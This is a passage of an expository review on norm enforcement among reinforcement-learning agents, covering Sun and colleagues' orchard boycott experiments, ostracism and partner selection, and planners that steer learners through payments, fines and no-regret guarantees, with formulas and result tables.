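A rule about training rewards is harder to check because outsiders cannot see those rewards. Sun and colleagues reason that an agent breaks such a rule to gain something, so the breach should show in what it does or collects. To detect agents without diminishing rewards, they trained one group with them and one without, and recorded 5,000 runs from each group. They then trained a small neural network to tell the two groups apart from the sequence of rewards. They suggest that a similar classifier might recognise whether a self-driving car's maker had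 left out a function for giving way to others.

The mathematics assumes one detector whose labels everyone shares. If each owner built its own, compliant agents could disagree about whom to boycott, and the pressure on any one violator would weaken. A shared detector avoids this, but if it labelled an innocent agent a violator, the whole majority would boycott that agent.

The labels can also change from step to step, which matters if the violator is going to learn restraint. If the detector flagged any picker that had ever taken more than three apples at a time, a picker that overpicked once would face the boycott however well it behaved afterwards, and would have no reason to reform. If the detector looked only at recent behaviour, the picker could escape the boycott by complying.

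### The boycotting reward, one step at a time

Once the detector has labelled the agents, each compliant agent learns from a training reward that falls when the defectors do well. Sun and colleagues define it as

$$R'_i=R_i-B\times\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N}D_t(j)\,R_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}D_t(j)}$$

There are $N$ agents, $R_i$ is what agent $i$ collects at this step, and $D_t(j)$ is the detector's label for agent $j$. The fraction is the average observed reward of the flagged agents, with their total reward on the top and their number on the bottom. The boycotting ratio $B$ sets how heavily that average counts. When $B$ is 0, the agent maximises only its own harvest.

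Suppose the detector has flagged only picker 5. In one step, picker 1 collects one apple and picker 5 collects three. If $B$ is 0.5, picker 1's training reward is $1-0.5\times3=-0.5$, although its owner still receives the apple.

Comparing picker 1's choices shows the effect on behaviour. Suppose it can either go to a quiet tree and collect two apples while picker 5 collects three elsewhere, or hurry to the tree picker 5 is heading for and take one apple, leaving only one for picker 5. Its training reward is $2-3B$ at the quiet tree and $1-B$ at the contested one.

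| Boycotting ratio | Quiet tree | Contested tree | Better choice for picker 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Quiet tree |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | Contested tree |
| 2 | −4 | −1 | Contested tree |

If picker 1 goes to the contested tree, it loses one apple and picker 5, the violator, loses two. Picker 1 prefers to go when $B$ times the violator's loss is greater than its own, which here means when $B$ is above 0.5. In general, a compliant agent will give up almost $B$ apples for each apple the violator loses. A higher $B$ therefore makes more ways of boycotting worthwhile to the compliant agents, but their owners lose more and may not agree to it.

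Because the formula takes an average over violators, the incentive to boycott any one of them weakens as their number grows. If the detector had flagged two pickers, taking two apples from one of them would lower the average by only one, and picker 1 would go to the contested tree only if $B$ were above 1. With four flagged pickers, $B$ would have to be above 2. A ratio that produces a strong boycott of one violator may therefore produce almost none when there are several, unless a single move hurts more than one of them.

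Real agents learn over many steps, so picker 1 could also discover slower tactics, such as learning which trees picker 5 usually visits and getting there early. A designer in the warehouse calculates the punishment from a small table of payoffs, but an orchard with trees, distances and a thousand steps has no such table. Sun and colleagues specify what the compliant agents are rewarded for, and the learning algorithm finds the tactics.

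This is perhaps the proposal's greatest attraction, but it makes the result harder to predict. If two pickers each take three apples from the same tree, they take six in total, which is enough to kill it. A boycott that draws pickers to the same trees could therefore damage the orchard even if every boycotter keeps to the limit. The formula doesn't enforce that limit, so the boycotters' owners have to add it separately.

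### Two cases the formula leaves open

When everyone complies, the detector flags nobody and the fraction becomes zero divided by zero. The obvious convention is to set the penalty to zero in this case. Compliant agents then maximise their own harvests until a violator appears, and the boycott distorts their training only while a violator is present.

The other case arises because the sum runs over all $N$ agents, including agent $i$ itself. Suppose picker 1 uses the formula and the detector flags picker 1 and nobody else. The average reward of the flagged agents is then picker 1's own reward, and the formula becomes

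$$R'_1=R_1-B\,R_1=(1-B)\,R_1$$

At $B=0.5$, every apple counts for half as much, but picker 1's best policy stays the same because all its rewards shrink by the same factor. At $B=1$, its training reward is always zero, so it has nothing to learn from. At $B=2$, each apple counts as −1, so picker 1 learns to avoid all apples, including those it may legally take.

This would work poorly as a punishment for agents that adopt the formula and then overpick. It would not discourage overpicking at ratios below 1, and it would discourage all picking at ratios above 1. It also would not punish the most likely violator, an agent whose owner never adopted the formula. Leaving agent $i$ out of both sums would solve the problem, with the penalty again set to zero if no other agent is flagged.

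### Competing with a violator or refusing to deal with it

Sun and colleagues use "boycott" to mean that compliant agents seek out the resources a violator wants, which is nearly the opposite of the everyday sense of refusing to deal with someone. In the orchard, such a refusal would help the violator, because it doesn't need a partner to pick apples and would have fewer rivals if the others kept away.

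The kind of boycott that can work depends on whether agents can avoid one another. *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* (Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, 2009) uses this distinction to classify sanctions. When agents can avoid one another, exclusion is itself the penalty. In the paper's network, an agent reaches a partner through a chain of neighbours, any of which can block a known violator. For example, if a file-sharing network forbade files above 100 MB, a member that kept sending larger ones would gradually lose access to everyone.

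Where agents cannot avoid one another, an agent must encounter a violator again to punish it. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues point out that when the rule is to cooperate, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent can punish only by ceasing to cooperate, which breaks the rule and may start a spiral of retaliation. The orchard boycott avoids this because a picker can take three apples from a violator's tree without breaking any rule.

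*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses a prisoner's dilemma in which learning agents can refuse to keep a partner. Defecting always gains an agent $c$ in the current round, and having a cooperative partner is worth $b$. Under a rule called Out-for-Tat, two agents stay together only if both cooperated. Otherwise the learning agent gets a new partner at random. A defector therefore gains $c$ now but may lose a cooperative partner.

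They proved that the average course of learning leads to universal defection if partners always stay together or always separate. Out-for-Tat can increase cooperation, but only if the agents differ enough in how often they cooperate. In a game of two rounds, the condition is

$$b\times\text{variance}>2c$$

where the variance measures how widely the agents' rates of cooperation are spread. If all the agents are alike, a new partner is as good as the old one, so losing a partner costs nothing. Suppose instead that half of them cooperate 90% of the time and half 10%. The variance is then 0.16, and $b$ must be more than 12.5 times $c$. Longer games make the condition easier to meet. Russell and colleagues call the mechanism "a weak form of ostracism", because a rejected defector can still meet other partners.

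Agents can also learn for themselves whom to refuse. In the experiments in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026), each of 32 agents chose a partner by looking at the candidates' past actions and then played a prisoner's dilemma. Eventually, nobody chose the agents that mainly exploited others. But those exploiters could still choose partners themselves, so the refusal took away only some of their games.

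More information did not always help the cooperators. When agents could see a partner's identity but only its latest action, fewer than 30% of interactions ended in mutual cooperation. Son and colleagues explain that a defector then only has to learn to exploit the one partner it has chosen, while a popular cooperator has to learn to defend itself against several defectors at once.

In both studies, agents maximised their own payoffs, with no added penalty for a violator's success. An agent can benefit from leaving an exploiter because its next partner may treat it better. A picker that races to a violator's tree may get fewer apples than it could have found elsewhere, so it usually won't go unless its training reward is changed. Refusing to interact with violators is therefore the easier sanction wherever agents depend on partners. When violators can take from a shared resource without anyone's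 consent, the remaining option is to compete with them for it.

### Strength in numbers

For a shared resource, the boycott needs no authority, and the violator's owner doesn't have to consent to it or even know about it. Sun and colleagues argue that a society of such agents would be "self-balancing", because a majority that agreed on a rule could make breaking it unprofitable for a minority. In their simulations with four compliant agents and one violator, a high enough boycotting ratio meant that breaking the rule brought less reward than following it.

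The same reasoning implies that a boycott is weaker when fewer agents accept the rule. A lone violator among five pickers must compete with four compliant pickers for its trees. If three of the five overpick, the two compliant pickers must divide their efforts, and the averaging in the formula reduces their incentive to obstruct any one of the three. Sun and colleagues accept that a boycott would then fail and that all the agents would eventually defect.

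## What the boycott experiments found

Sun and colleagues never tested a boycott with so few supporters. At least 80% of the agents complied in each of their three 2019 experiments, which used small neural networks in a simulated orchard. Nobody appears to have published a replication or direct extension since. The conference version is a three-page abstract that describes the method without results, so the evidence comes from the longer version of the paper.

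### How the pickers learned

The orchard is a grid of 20 by 20 cells. A picker can move up to three cells per step, so it can cross the grid in about seven steps. It sees only the cells within two steps in detail, but it also receives the exact position of every apple and every other picker. A boycotter therefore never has to search for a violator or guess which trees are left. When a tree dies, a new one appears at a random location elsewhere.

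Each picker learned by a version of deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimated the return from each of 33 available actions. The picker usually took the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes took a random one in case it was better. It then corrected its estimates using a store of the most recent 5,000 steps, or five episodes, so it learned from how the others had behaved lately. The pickers did not share their estimates.

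Training lasted 30,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Sun and colleagues then averaged the harvests over 100 episodes. They report all results as apples harvested, not training rewards.

### One violator among five

In one experiment, four pickers kept to a quota of three apples at a time and the fifth took up to five. All five were otherwise equally capable. Counting apples identified the violator without error.

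The greed experiment used a rule about training rewards instead. One strong picker could gather five apples in one step, while weaker pickers needed two steps. The rule required every picker to train with the strict version of Sun and colleagues' diminishing reward, with a threshold of two apples over the previous three steps. Picking five apples at once earned a reward of 5, then −1 in each of the next three steps, so pickers had little reason to hurry to another tree. The strong picker ignored the rule and maximised its harvest.

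The table gives the average harvest per episode at each boycotting ratio $B$, the weight that compliant pickers put on the violator's harvest.

| | Quota: each compliant picker | Quota: violator | Greed: each compliant picker | Greed: violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone complies** | 984.7 | 984.7 | 796.2 (weak) | 887.2 (strong) |
| **$B=0$** | 976.0 | 1063.3 | 795.5 | 1110.0 |
| **$B=0.5$** | 963.8 | 1013.9 | 791.2 | 1045.0 |
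| **$B=1$** | 949.5 | 891.7 | 777.8 | 969.0 |
| **$B=1.5$** | 948.6 | 871.7 | 762.2 | 869.6 |
| **$B=2$** | 909.9 | 818.0 | 703.1 | 859.6 |

The top row shows what the violator would have collected by complying. In the quota experiment, overpicking without a boycott gained the violator 78.6 apples, or 8%. At a ratio of 1, the violator collected 93 fewer apples than by complying. Interpolating linearly between the results at 0.5 and 1 gives a break-even ratio of about 0.62. In the greed experiment, the same calculation gives about 1.41.

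These break-even points are rough, because the violator's harvest falls unevenly as the ratio rises. In the quota experiment, raising the ratio from 0.5 to 1 reduced its harvest by 122.2 apples, but raising it from 1 to 1.5 reduced it by only another 20. Perhaps a ratio of 1 made some new way of blocking the violator worthwhile, or the larger drop may have been an accident of training.

Sun and colleagues attribute the higher break-even point in the greed experiment to the violator's strength, but their figures allow a more exact explanation. When the ratio rose from 0 to 2, the violator lost 245.3 apples in the quota experiment and 250.4 in the greed experiment, so the boycott took about as much from a strong picker as from an ordinary one. But the strong picker had gained 222.8 apples by breaking the rule, nearly three times as much as the ordinary one, so the boycott had to take more from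 it before complying became the better choice.

At the lowest tested ratio that made violation unprofitable, the boycott reduced the compliant pickers' harvest by 2.7% in the quota experiment and by 4.2% in the greed experiment.

Raising the ratio from 1.5 to 2 in the greed experiment reduced each compliant picker's harvest by another 59.1 apples, but the violator's by only another 10. The pickers trained at a ratio of 2 even seem to have done worse by their own standard, measured as a compliant picker's harvest minus twice the violator's. They scored −1,016, while those trained at 1.5 scored −977. This calculation ignores discounting and the diminishing reward, so it is only approximate, but it suggests that the pickers trained at the higher ratio got in one another's way or had not finished learning.

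### How much harm the violations did

Overpicking did not reduce the total harvest in the simulation, even though the quota is meant to protect the orchard. The five pickers together collected 4,923.5 apples when everyone complied, and 4,967.3 when one overpicked and nobody boycotted it. With a boycotting ratio of 2, the total fell to 4,457.6, about 10% less than with no boycott.

The likely reason is that a new tree replaces every dead one. Overpicking then moves the supply of apples around the grid without exhausting it, whereas overfishing can make a fishery collapse.

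The greed rule did even less to protect weak pickers. When the strong picker broke it, the gap between strong and weak widened from 91 apples to 314.5, almost entirely because the strong picker collected more. If the four compliant pickers were all weak, as the set-up implies, each lost only 0.7 of an apple. (The paper's text gives 81 for the smaller gap, which doesn't match its table.)

The boycott still lowered what violators earned, which matters to an owner deciding whether to comply. However, the experiments cannot show whether a boycott would save a shared resource, because the violations did little damage to it.

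### Two possible violators among ten

In their third experiment, Sun and colleagues increased the orchard's population to ten pickers with the same quota and used a boycotting ratio of 2. Eight pickers always complied. The researchers assigned each of the other two to comply or overpick, and trained all ten afresh for each combination. This is a small example of empirical game-theoretic analysis, which uses simulation to estimate what whole policies earn against each other. Leibo and colleagues did much the same with Gathering.

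The two pickers are interchangeable, so the table needs to show only one picker's harvest.

| | Other picker complies | Other picker overpicks |
|---|---|---|
| **No boycott: comply** | 728.1 | 677.4 |
| **No boycott: overpick** | 935.0 | 844.2 |
| **Boycott: comply** | 728.1 | 683.1 |
| **Boycott: overpick** | 481.0 | 677.8 |

Without a boycott, a picker gets 206.9 more apples by overpicking than by complying if the other picker complies, and 166.8 more if the other overpicks. Mutual overpicking is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. With the boycott, complying is better whatever the other picker does, so mutual compliance becomes the only equilibrium. Sun and colleagues describe this as transferring the equilibrium from mutual defection to mutual compliance.

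Without a boycott, these two pickers each get 844.2 if both overpick and 728.1 if both comply, so they would choose to overpick even if they could make a binding agreement. The game between them is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma. If overpicking harms anyone, it must be the other eight, whose harvests the paper doesn't report. Sun and colleagues say that a regulation may be worth enforcing even where the game is not a social dilemma. They also describe the 844.2 as a short-term gain that sacrifices sustainability, but that figure covers a whole episode and the trees keep coming back, so the simulation has no later period in which the pickers would suffer for it.

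With the boycott, each picker instead gets 50.3 fewer apples when both overpick than when both comply. Two owners therefore could not profit by agreeing to break the rule together. Brafman and Tennenholtz's warehouse calculation did not cover this case, because it assumed that violators act alone.

The new equilibrium is less secure than it looks in the table. Complying is better by 247.1 apples if the other picker complies, but by only 5.3, or less than 1%, if the other picker overpicks. Sun and colleagues do not report how much their results varied between training runs, or whether they trained each combination more than once. Averaging over 100 test episodes reduces the effect of chance within episodes, but not the effect of differences in what the pickers happened to learn. Those differences can be large, as they were in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's small grid.

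A lone violator lost almost half its harvest, probably not by chance, but a difference of 5.3 apples could easily be chance. The same table gives some reason for caution, because boycotting did not appear to reduce a compliant picker's harvest. When facing an overpicker, a compliant picker collected 677.4 apples without the boycott and 683.1 with it, whereas compliant pickers in the quota experiment lost 6.8% at the same ratio. Sharing the work among nine boycotters might have reduced the loss for each, or the gain might just be chance.

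If the 5.3 had the opposite sign in a new run, mutual overpicking would also be an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If a picker thought there was even a 3% chance that the other would comply, it would still do better on average by complying, because it would lose so much as the only violator.

### Why a second violator weakens the boycott

A lone violator lost 454 apples to the boycott. Two violators lost 166.4 each, or 332.8 together, so the compliant pickers took less in total from two violators than from one.

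Boycotts can differ in strength even when the same proportion of agents comply. Four out of five pickers complied in the quota experiment, and eight out of ten complied here when both of the others overpicked, with a boycotting ratio of 2 in both cases. The violator in the quota experiment ended up 166.7 apples worse off than if it had complied, while each of the two violators here was worse off by 5.3. Sun and colleagues state their goal in terms of a compliant share of at least 80%, which both cases meet.

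The paper does not discuss the weakening, so any explanation is inference from its figures and formula. Part of the weakening probably comes from having fewer boycotters per violator. A lone violator faces nine boycotters, because the other assigned picker also complies, while two violators face eight, or four each. The nine boycotters each took about 50 apples from the lone violator. If eight boycotters had each taken the same amount, two violators would have lost about 202 apples each. They actually lost 166 each, so the lower ratio could account for most of the weakening, but not all of it.

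The averaging in the boycotting reward may account for the rest. When there are two violators, a ratio of 2 creates only as strong an incentive against each as a ratio of 1 does against a single violator. In the quota experiment, a ratio of 1 took about 70% as much from the violator as a ratio of 2 did.

Penalising compliant pickers for the violators' total harvest would remove this effect, but the penalty would also grow with the number of violators. Sun and colleagues tested only the average, so training the same ten pickers with the total would help show how much the averaging matters.

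A third violator would face even fewer boycotters and dilute the average further. With so little margin left at two, it might well gain by overpicking, and then others would have a reason to join it. This would fit Sun and colleagues' claim that a boycott fails when too few agents support it, but no experiment of theirs went below 80% compliance. (Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, did test populations that were only half compliant, but their language-model agents punished rule-breakers by reporting them for removal, not by taking resources they wanted.)

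### Violators that could not change their minds

Sun and colleagues decided before training which pickers would comply, and no picker could switch. The violator in the quota experiment could learn better routes through the orchard but not to stop at three apples. Its harvest shows that it would have done better by complying. An agent that could learn whether to comply might not discover this, because it would have to comply for long enough to notice the benefit while the other pickers were also changing their behaviour.

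Two later studies let agents make this choice, though with other kinds of penalty. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had two agents play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and learn both whether to cooperate and whether to stay connected. Disconnected agents earned nothing. The researchers ran each condition 15 times. When both agents learned from scratch, cooperation did not emerge, even if they could disconnect at every step. It also did not emerge when one agent was fixed to always disconnect from a defector. Cooperation emerged when one agent always cooperated and both could disconnect at every step, but it collapsed when they could disconnect only every second step.

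Ueshima and colleagues conclude that agents first learn to cooperate, and that shunning defectors then reinforces cooperation. This order makes sense when the penalty is losing a partner, because a partner is worth keeping only if it cooperates. A violator in the orchard loses apples to its competitors whether or not it benefits from interacting with them, so it may get a clearer signal.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reported more encouraging results. Its agents could fine one another directly, but gave up some of their own reward to do so. In one game, two agents earned 1 for each coin they picked up, but taking a coin of the other's colour reduced the other agent's reward by 2. A full fine was 1.1, slightly more than the coin was worth. Across five training runs, the agents quickly learned to leave each other's coins alone.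 They stopped defecting although they were free to continue, a choice the pickers in Sun and colleagues' experiments never had. However, a fine is a more direct penalty than a boycott because it reaches the violator at the moment it defects, whereas a picker whose next tree is empty has to connect that with having overpicked earlier.

Tang and colleagues' agents also had to learn what counted as defection. When the researchers removed the part of the system that learned this, the pair's total reward fell from 24.6 to almost zero. Among Sun and colleagues' experiments, only the greed experiment needed a trained classifier. They tested it on 2,000 recorded runs held out of its training and found it highly accurate, especially when it had a longer sequence of rewards. They reported its accuracy separately from the harvests, so the effect of its mistakes on the boycott is unknown. The violators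 in those recordings had also learned with no detector to avoid. A picker that lost apples whenever the classifier flagged it might learn to look compliant without complying.

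## The case for payments and fines from an outside party

A boycott needs a large majority of agents whose owners will give up part of their harvest, and in the experiments it weakened sharply when there was a second violator. An outside planner does not need owners to make this sacrifice. It leaves agents free to act and changes only what they earn, so it can influence even an entirely selfish agent, provided the agent's training reward includes the planner's payments and fines. The planner also takes over enforcement. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that enforcing a norm often creates its own free-rider problem, because each agent would rather leave the effort to others.

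Road tolls are the classic example. Garrido-Merchán describes a network in which drivers choose between two roads. One road always has a cost of 1, such as travel time. The other has a cost of $x$, the share of drivers who use it. The second road never costs more than the first, so everyone takes it and has a cost of 1. If half the drivers took each road, the average cost would be $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times1=0.75$. A toll of $x$ on the second road produces this split without any orders, because it raises that road's total cost to $2x$, which equals 1 when half the drivers use it. Garrido-Merchán points out that a better learning algorithm would not help, since the drivers are already choosing correctly given the costs they face.

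The toll alone leaves drivers no better off, because each still bears a total cost of 1. The planner collects the saving of 0.25 per driver as revenue, and drivers gain only if the planner returns it.

### Promises that cost nothing

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies a planner with much less power than a toll authority. The planner can only promise money for particular combinations of actions, and cannot fine anyone, forbid an action or change the rules. It assumes only that the agents avoid dominated actions. An action is dominated if some alternative is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case.

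In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast provider to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself. Sharing a provider halves these payoffs.

| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 uses fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 uses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The planner wants the agents to use different providers. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both use the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one:

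| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 uses fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 uses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Agent 1 now does better with the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 does better with the slow one whatever agent 1 does. They therefore use different providers, and the planner pays nothing because the conditions for payment aren't met. Smaller promises would also have worked, as long as agent 1's was above 1 and agent 2's was above 4.

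### The price of an outcome

Promises are not always free. Let $z$ be the combination of actions that the planner wants, with $z_i$ for agent $i$'s part and $z_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and let $U_i$ be agent $i$'s payoff. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that the lowest price of securing $z$ in a finite game is

$$k(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{a}\,U_i(a,z_{-i})-U_i(z)\right]$$

where $a$ ranges over all of agent $i$'s actions. For each agent, the planner finds the most that the agent could gain by deviating while everyone else did as the planner wished. The price is the sum of these gains.

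The proof relies on the planner promising more money than it expects to pay. The planner offers agent $i$ money only for choosing $z_i$, since rewarding any other action would make $z_i$ less attractive. The offer for cases where another agent deviates can be as large as necessary, because the planner never expects to pay it. When all the others do as the planner wishes, the planner has to pay, and the least it can pay is agent $i$'s best gain from deviating. If this leaves the agent indifferent, a larger offer for one of the other cases breaks the tie at no cost.

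A Nash equilibrium therefore costs the planner nothing, since no agent gains by deviating from it, and every other outcome has a positive price. Both ways of dividing the two providers between the agents are equilibria, so the planner could secure either for free. Mutual restraint in the orchard's prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, because each picker gains 1 by overpicking. Securing it costs the planner 2 per round but raises the pair's combined payoff from 2 to 6.

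The same formula applies to the ten-picker experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which two pickers might overpick. Without a boycott, getting both to comply takes a payment of $2\times(935.0-728.1)=413.8$ apples an episode, twice what one of them gains by overpicking alone. This assumes that the other eight comply without payment, as they did in the experiment. If all ten had the same incentive to overpick, the payments would total 2,069 apples, more than a quarter of what they would harvest.

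The planner might not get good value for this, because it would spend 413.8 apples and the two pickers' combined harvest would fall by 232.2 when both comply. Only a benefit to the other eight could justify that.

A planner with the power to fine could get the same result without spending anything, by setting a fine of 207 apples that no agent would have to pay. However, although agents have no reason to refuse payments, they have good reason to avoid being subject to fines. Fines therefore require either authority over the agents or their owners' agreement in advance.

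A planner that can pay pickers but not fine them could still support a boycott. With the boycott, compliance by both pickers was already an equilibrium, but if one overpicked, the other gained only 5.3 apples by complying. The planner could promise 100 apples to a picker that complies while the other overpicks. This would raise the gain from complying in that case to 105.3 apples, and the planner would pay nothing as long as both complied.

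All of this requires that the planner can see what the agents do and that the agents believe it will pay, as Monderer and Tennenholtz state. If the agents had thought the planner was bankrupt, it could not have separated them in the provider example, even though it would never have had to pay. When agents have private information about their own circumstances, the planner cannot in general secure outcomes without paying.

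### A planner that anticipates learning

Promises, like threats, have no effect on a learning agent that has not yet encountered them. In the provider example, two such agents would sometimes both try the fast provider, and the planner would have to pay agent 1 the promised 10 until they learned to use different providers. The planner therefore has to consider how the agents learn as well as which outcome they should reach.

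Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, built a planner that learns which rewards and punishments to give agents. The planner tries to maximise $V$, the sum of the agents' original payoffs. Its incentives affect $V$ only by changing how the agents update their policies. The planner therefore predicts each agent's next update and chooses incentives according to how that update would change $V$.

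In the experiments, a single number $\theta_i$ sets agent $i$'s probability of cooperating. The agent changes it by

$$\Delta\theta_i=\eta_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\left(V_i+V_i^{p}\right)$$

where $V_i$ is its expected payoff from the game, $V_i^{p}$ is what it expects from the planner, and $\eta_i$ sets the size of its learning steps. After all the agents have updated, the total payoff is approximately

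$$V+\sum_i\Delta\theta_i\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_i}$$

The planner adjusts its incentives to increase this quantity. In the orchard's prisoner's dilemma, for example, if picker A shows restraint one percentage point more often, its own payoff falls by 0.01 but the pair's total rises by 0.02. Without incentives, A therefore learns to overpick. Because restraint raises the total, the planner learns to reward it until A's updates favour restraint.

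Baumann and colleagues tested this on three games between two agents that each began by cooperating a quarter of the time. The prisoner's dilemma uses the orchard's payoffs, so it has both greed and fear. Chicken has only greed, because being exploited is still better than mutual defection. The stag hunt has only fear. The researchers ran the planner for 4,000 episodes, then switched it off for another 4,000. The table gives the probability that both agents cooperated, averaged over ten training runs.

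| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No planner** | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| **With the planner** | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| **After its removal** | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

After the planner was removed, cooperation lasted only in the stag hunt. It is the one game of the three in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, so the planner only had to get the agents to start cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents went back to defecting. In chicken, the level of cooperation varied widely between runs and may still have been falling when the test ended, since one or both agents had a reason to defect again.

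Even where the planner had to stay, it handed out less over time. At first it rewarded cooperation, which took few payments because the agents rarely cooperated. Once they cooperated most of the time, it switched to punishing defection, which was by then rare. In the prisoner's dilemma, the amount it handed out per episode fell towards zero.

Baumann and colleagues also tested a planner with no money of its own, which could only give one agent what it took from the other. It therefore could not make mutual defection worse for both agents at once, or mutual cooperation better for both. It still achieved 91.4% mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and 98.9% in chicken, but the average in the stag hunt fell to 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 45.3 percentage points. Seven runs at 99% and three at 0% would give about that standard deviation.

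These results came from a planner that could calculate the agents' expected payoffs and learning steps exactly. When it had to estimate them from play, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52.2% in chicken. Its average intervention in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 0.77 to 3.31 per round. The researchers suggest that a planner could infer an agent's policy from its actions, but leave testing this to future work. They acknowledge that agents may have reasons to hide how they work.

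### Steering learners without knowing how they learn

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) replaces these detailed assumptions with the single assumption that the agents are no-regret learners. An agent's regret is how much more total reward it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, with the others behaving as they did. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time. Many standard algorithms have this property. The planner has to know the game, a target equilibrium and a limit on the agents' regret, but not which algorithms the agents use.

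A planner with a fixed total budget can fail against such learners. Suppose it has 100 units to spend, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and two agents are in the worse of two equilibria. The agents can stay in that equilibrium in any round where the planner's offers leave it intact. When the offers disrupt it, the agents can choose actions that make the planner pay them more than half a unit in total. This can happen at most 200 times before the money runs out, after which the agents return to the worse equilibrium and stay there. Their average regret over a long enough period is still close to zero.

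The proof uses agents built to behave this way, and other learners may be easier to steer. In Baumann and colleagues' stag hunt, the agents kept cooperating after the planner stopped spending. A planner that does not know how its agents learn cannot assume they will do the same.

The total budget therefore has to grow, but the average payment per round can still shrink to zero. In a game where each agent acts once per round, the planner pays an agent only if it plays its part in the target equilibrium. The payment is a small bonus $\alpha$ when everyone else does the same, and $1+\alpha$ when someone else deviates. The extra 1 compensates the agent for any loss caused by the others. When the others play their parts, the agent gains nothing by deviating, because the target is an equilibrium. Playing its part is therefore always better than deviating by at least $\alpha$.

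Each deviation then adds at least $\alpha$ to an agent's regret, so a limit on the agent's regret also limits how often it can deviate. Suppose two agents play for a million rounds and each has a regret of at most 1,000. With a bonus of 0.05, each can deviate in at most $1{,}000/0.05=20{,}000$ rounds, or 2% of the total. On average, the planner pays each agent at most 0.05 a round for its own compliance and 0.02 for the other's deviations, or 0.07 in total.

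Regret typically grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so over ten billion rounds it would be at most 100,000. The planner could then lower the bonus to 0.005, with each agent deviating at most 0.2% of the time and an average payment of at most 0.007. But the planner's maximum total bill per agent would grow from 70,000 to 70 million.

Average payments can fall to zero only if the target is an equilibrium. In the orchard's prisoner's dilemma, a planner that could not fine anyone would have to keep paying about 2 a round for as long as it wanted both pickers to show restraint.

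The cost also depends on what the planner can see. In a game with several stages, it may observe the agents' moves but not what they would have done elsewhere in the game. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed limit on the payment per round is then enough for every game. In one example, a version of the stag hunt, all the agents are hunting hares and the planner wants to persuade one of them to hunt stags. To avoid also paying agents in the equilibrium it wants, the planner has to attach the bonus to a situation that rarely arises, so the bonus has to be very large. Steering is still possible if the limit on each payment can rise over time, but progress is slow. Halving the guaranteed average payment takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times when the planner sees everything.

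### When the planner does not know what the agents want

A planner seldom knows the agents' payoffs, and the agents' owners may not want to reveal them. The planner could raise the payment for an action until an agent switches to it, which would show how much less the agent valued that action than its previous one. But learning agents respond to past payments as well as present ones, so the payment at which an agent switches can be misleading.

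*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that avoids this problem. The planner pays for every action but keeps lowering the payment for whatever the agent does, relative to the payments for its other actions. Over time, the average payments offset the agent's preferences. For example, if an agent values one action at 0.7 and another at 0.3, the average payments approach 0.8 and 1.2, so the planner can infer that the agent values the first action 0.4 more than the second. To study one agent, the planner pays the others generously to play specified actions while it learns how that agent responds.

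After learning the game, the planner can steer the agents towards the outcome that is worth most to it after payments. These payments need not shrink to zero, since an outcome may be worth paying for indefinitely. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the planner's average result approaches the best that any planner could guarantee against arbitrary no-regret learners.

The number of rounds this takes is a serious practical obstacle, because it has to grow at least roughly in proportion to the number of combinations of actions. Five of Sun and colleagues' pickers, with 33 actions each, have about 39 million combinations in a single step. A planner that knew more about the structure of the payoffs might need far fewer rounds, and whether it can steer the agents without learning the whole game is an open question.

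Their method covers games in which each agent acts once per round. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends the idea to games with several stages, in which the planner sees only the agents' moves. The planner estimates how much worse an action is than an agent's best option by testing two bonuses for that action. If the agent chooses the action at least three quarters of the time, the bonus was roughly enough to make up the difference. If the agent chooses it at most a quarter of the time, the bonus was too small. Each pair of tests cuts the range of possible values by at least 22%, so 16 pairs locate the difference to within 0.01.

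The planner then calculates the equilibrium it prefers and steers agents towards it with average payments that shrink to zero, which Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left as an open problem. The proof makes the strong assumption that agents learn separately in each test, which the planner labels as a new context. An agent that carried habits over between tests could mislead the planner.

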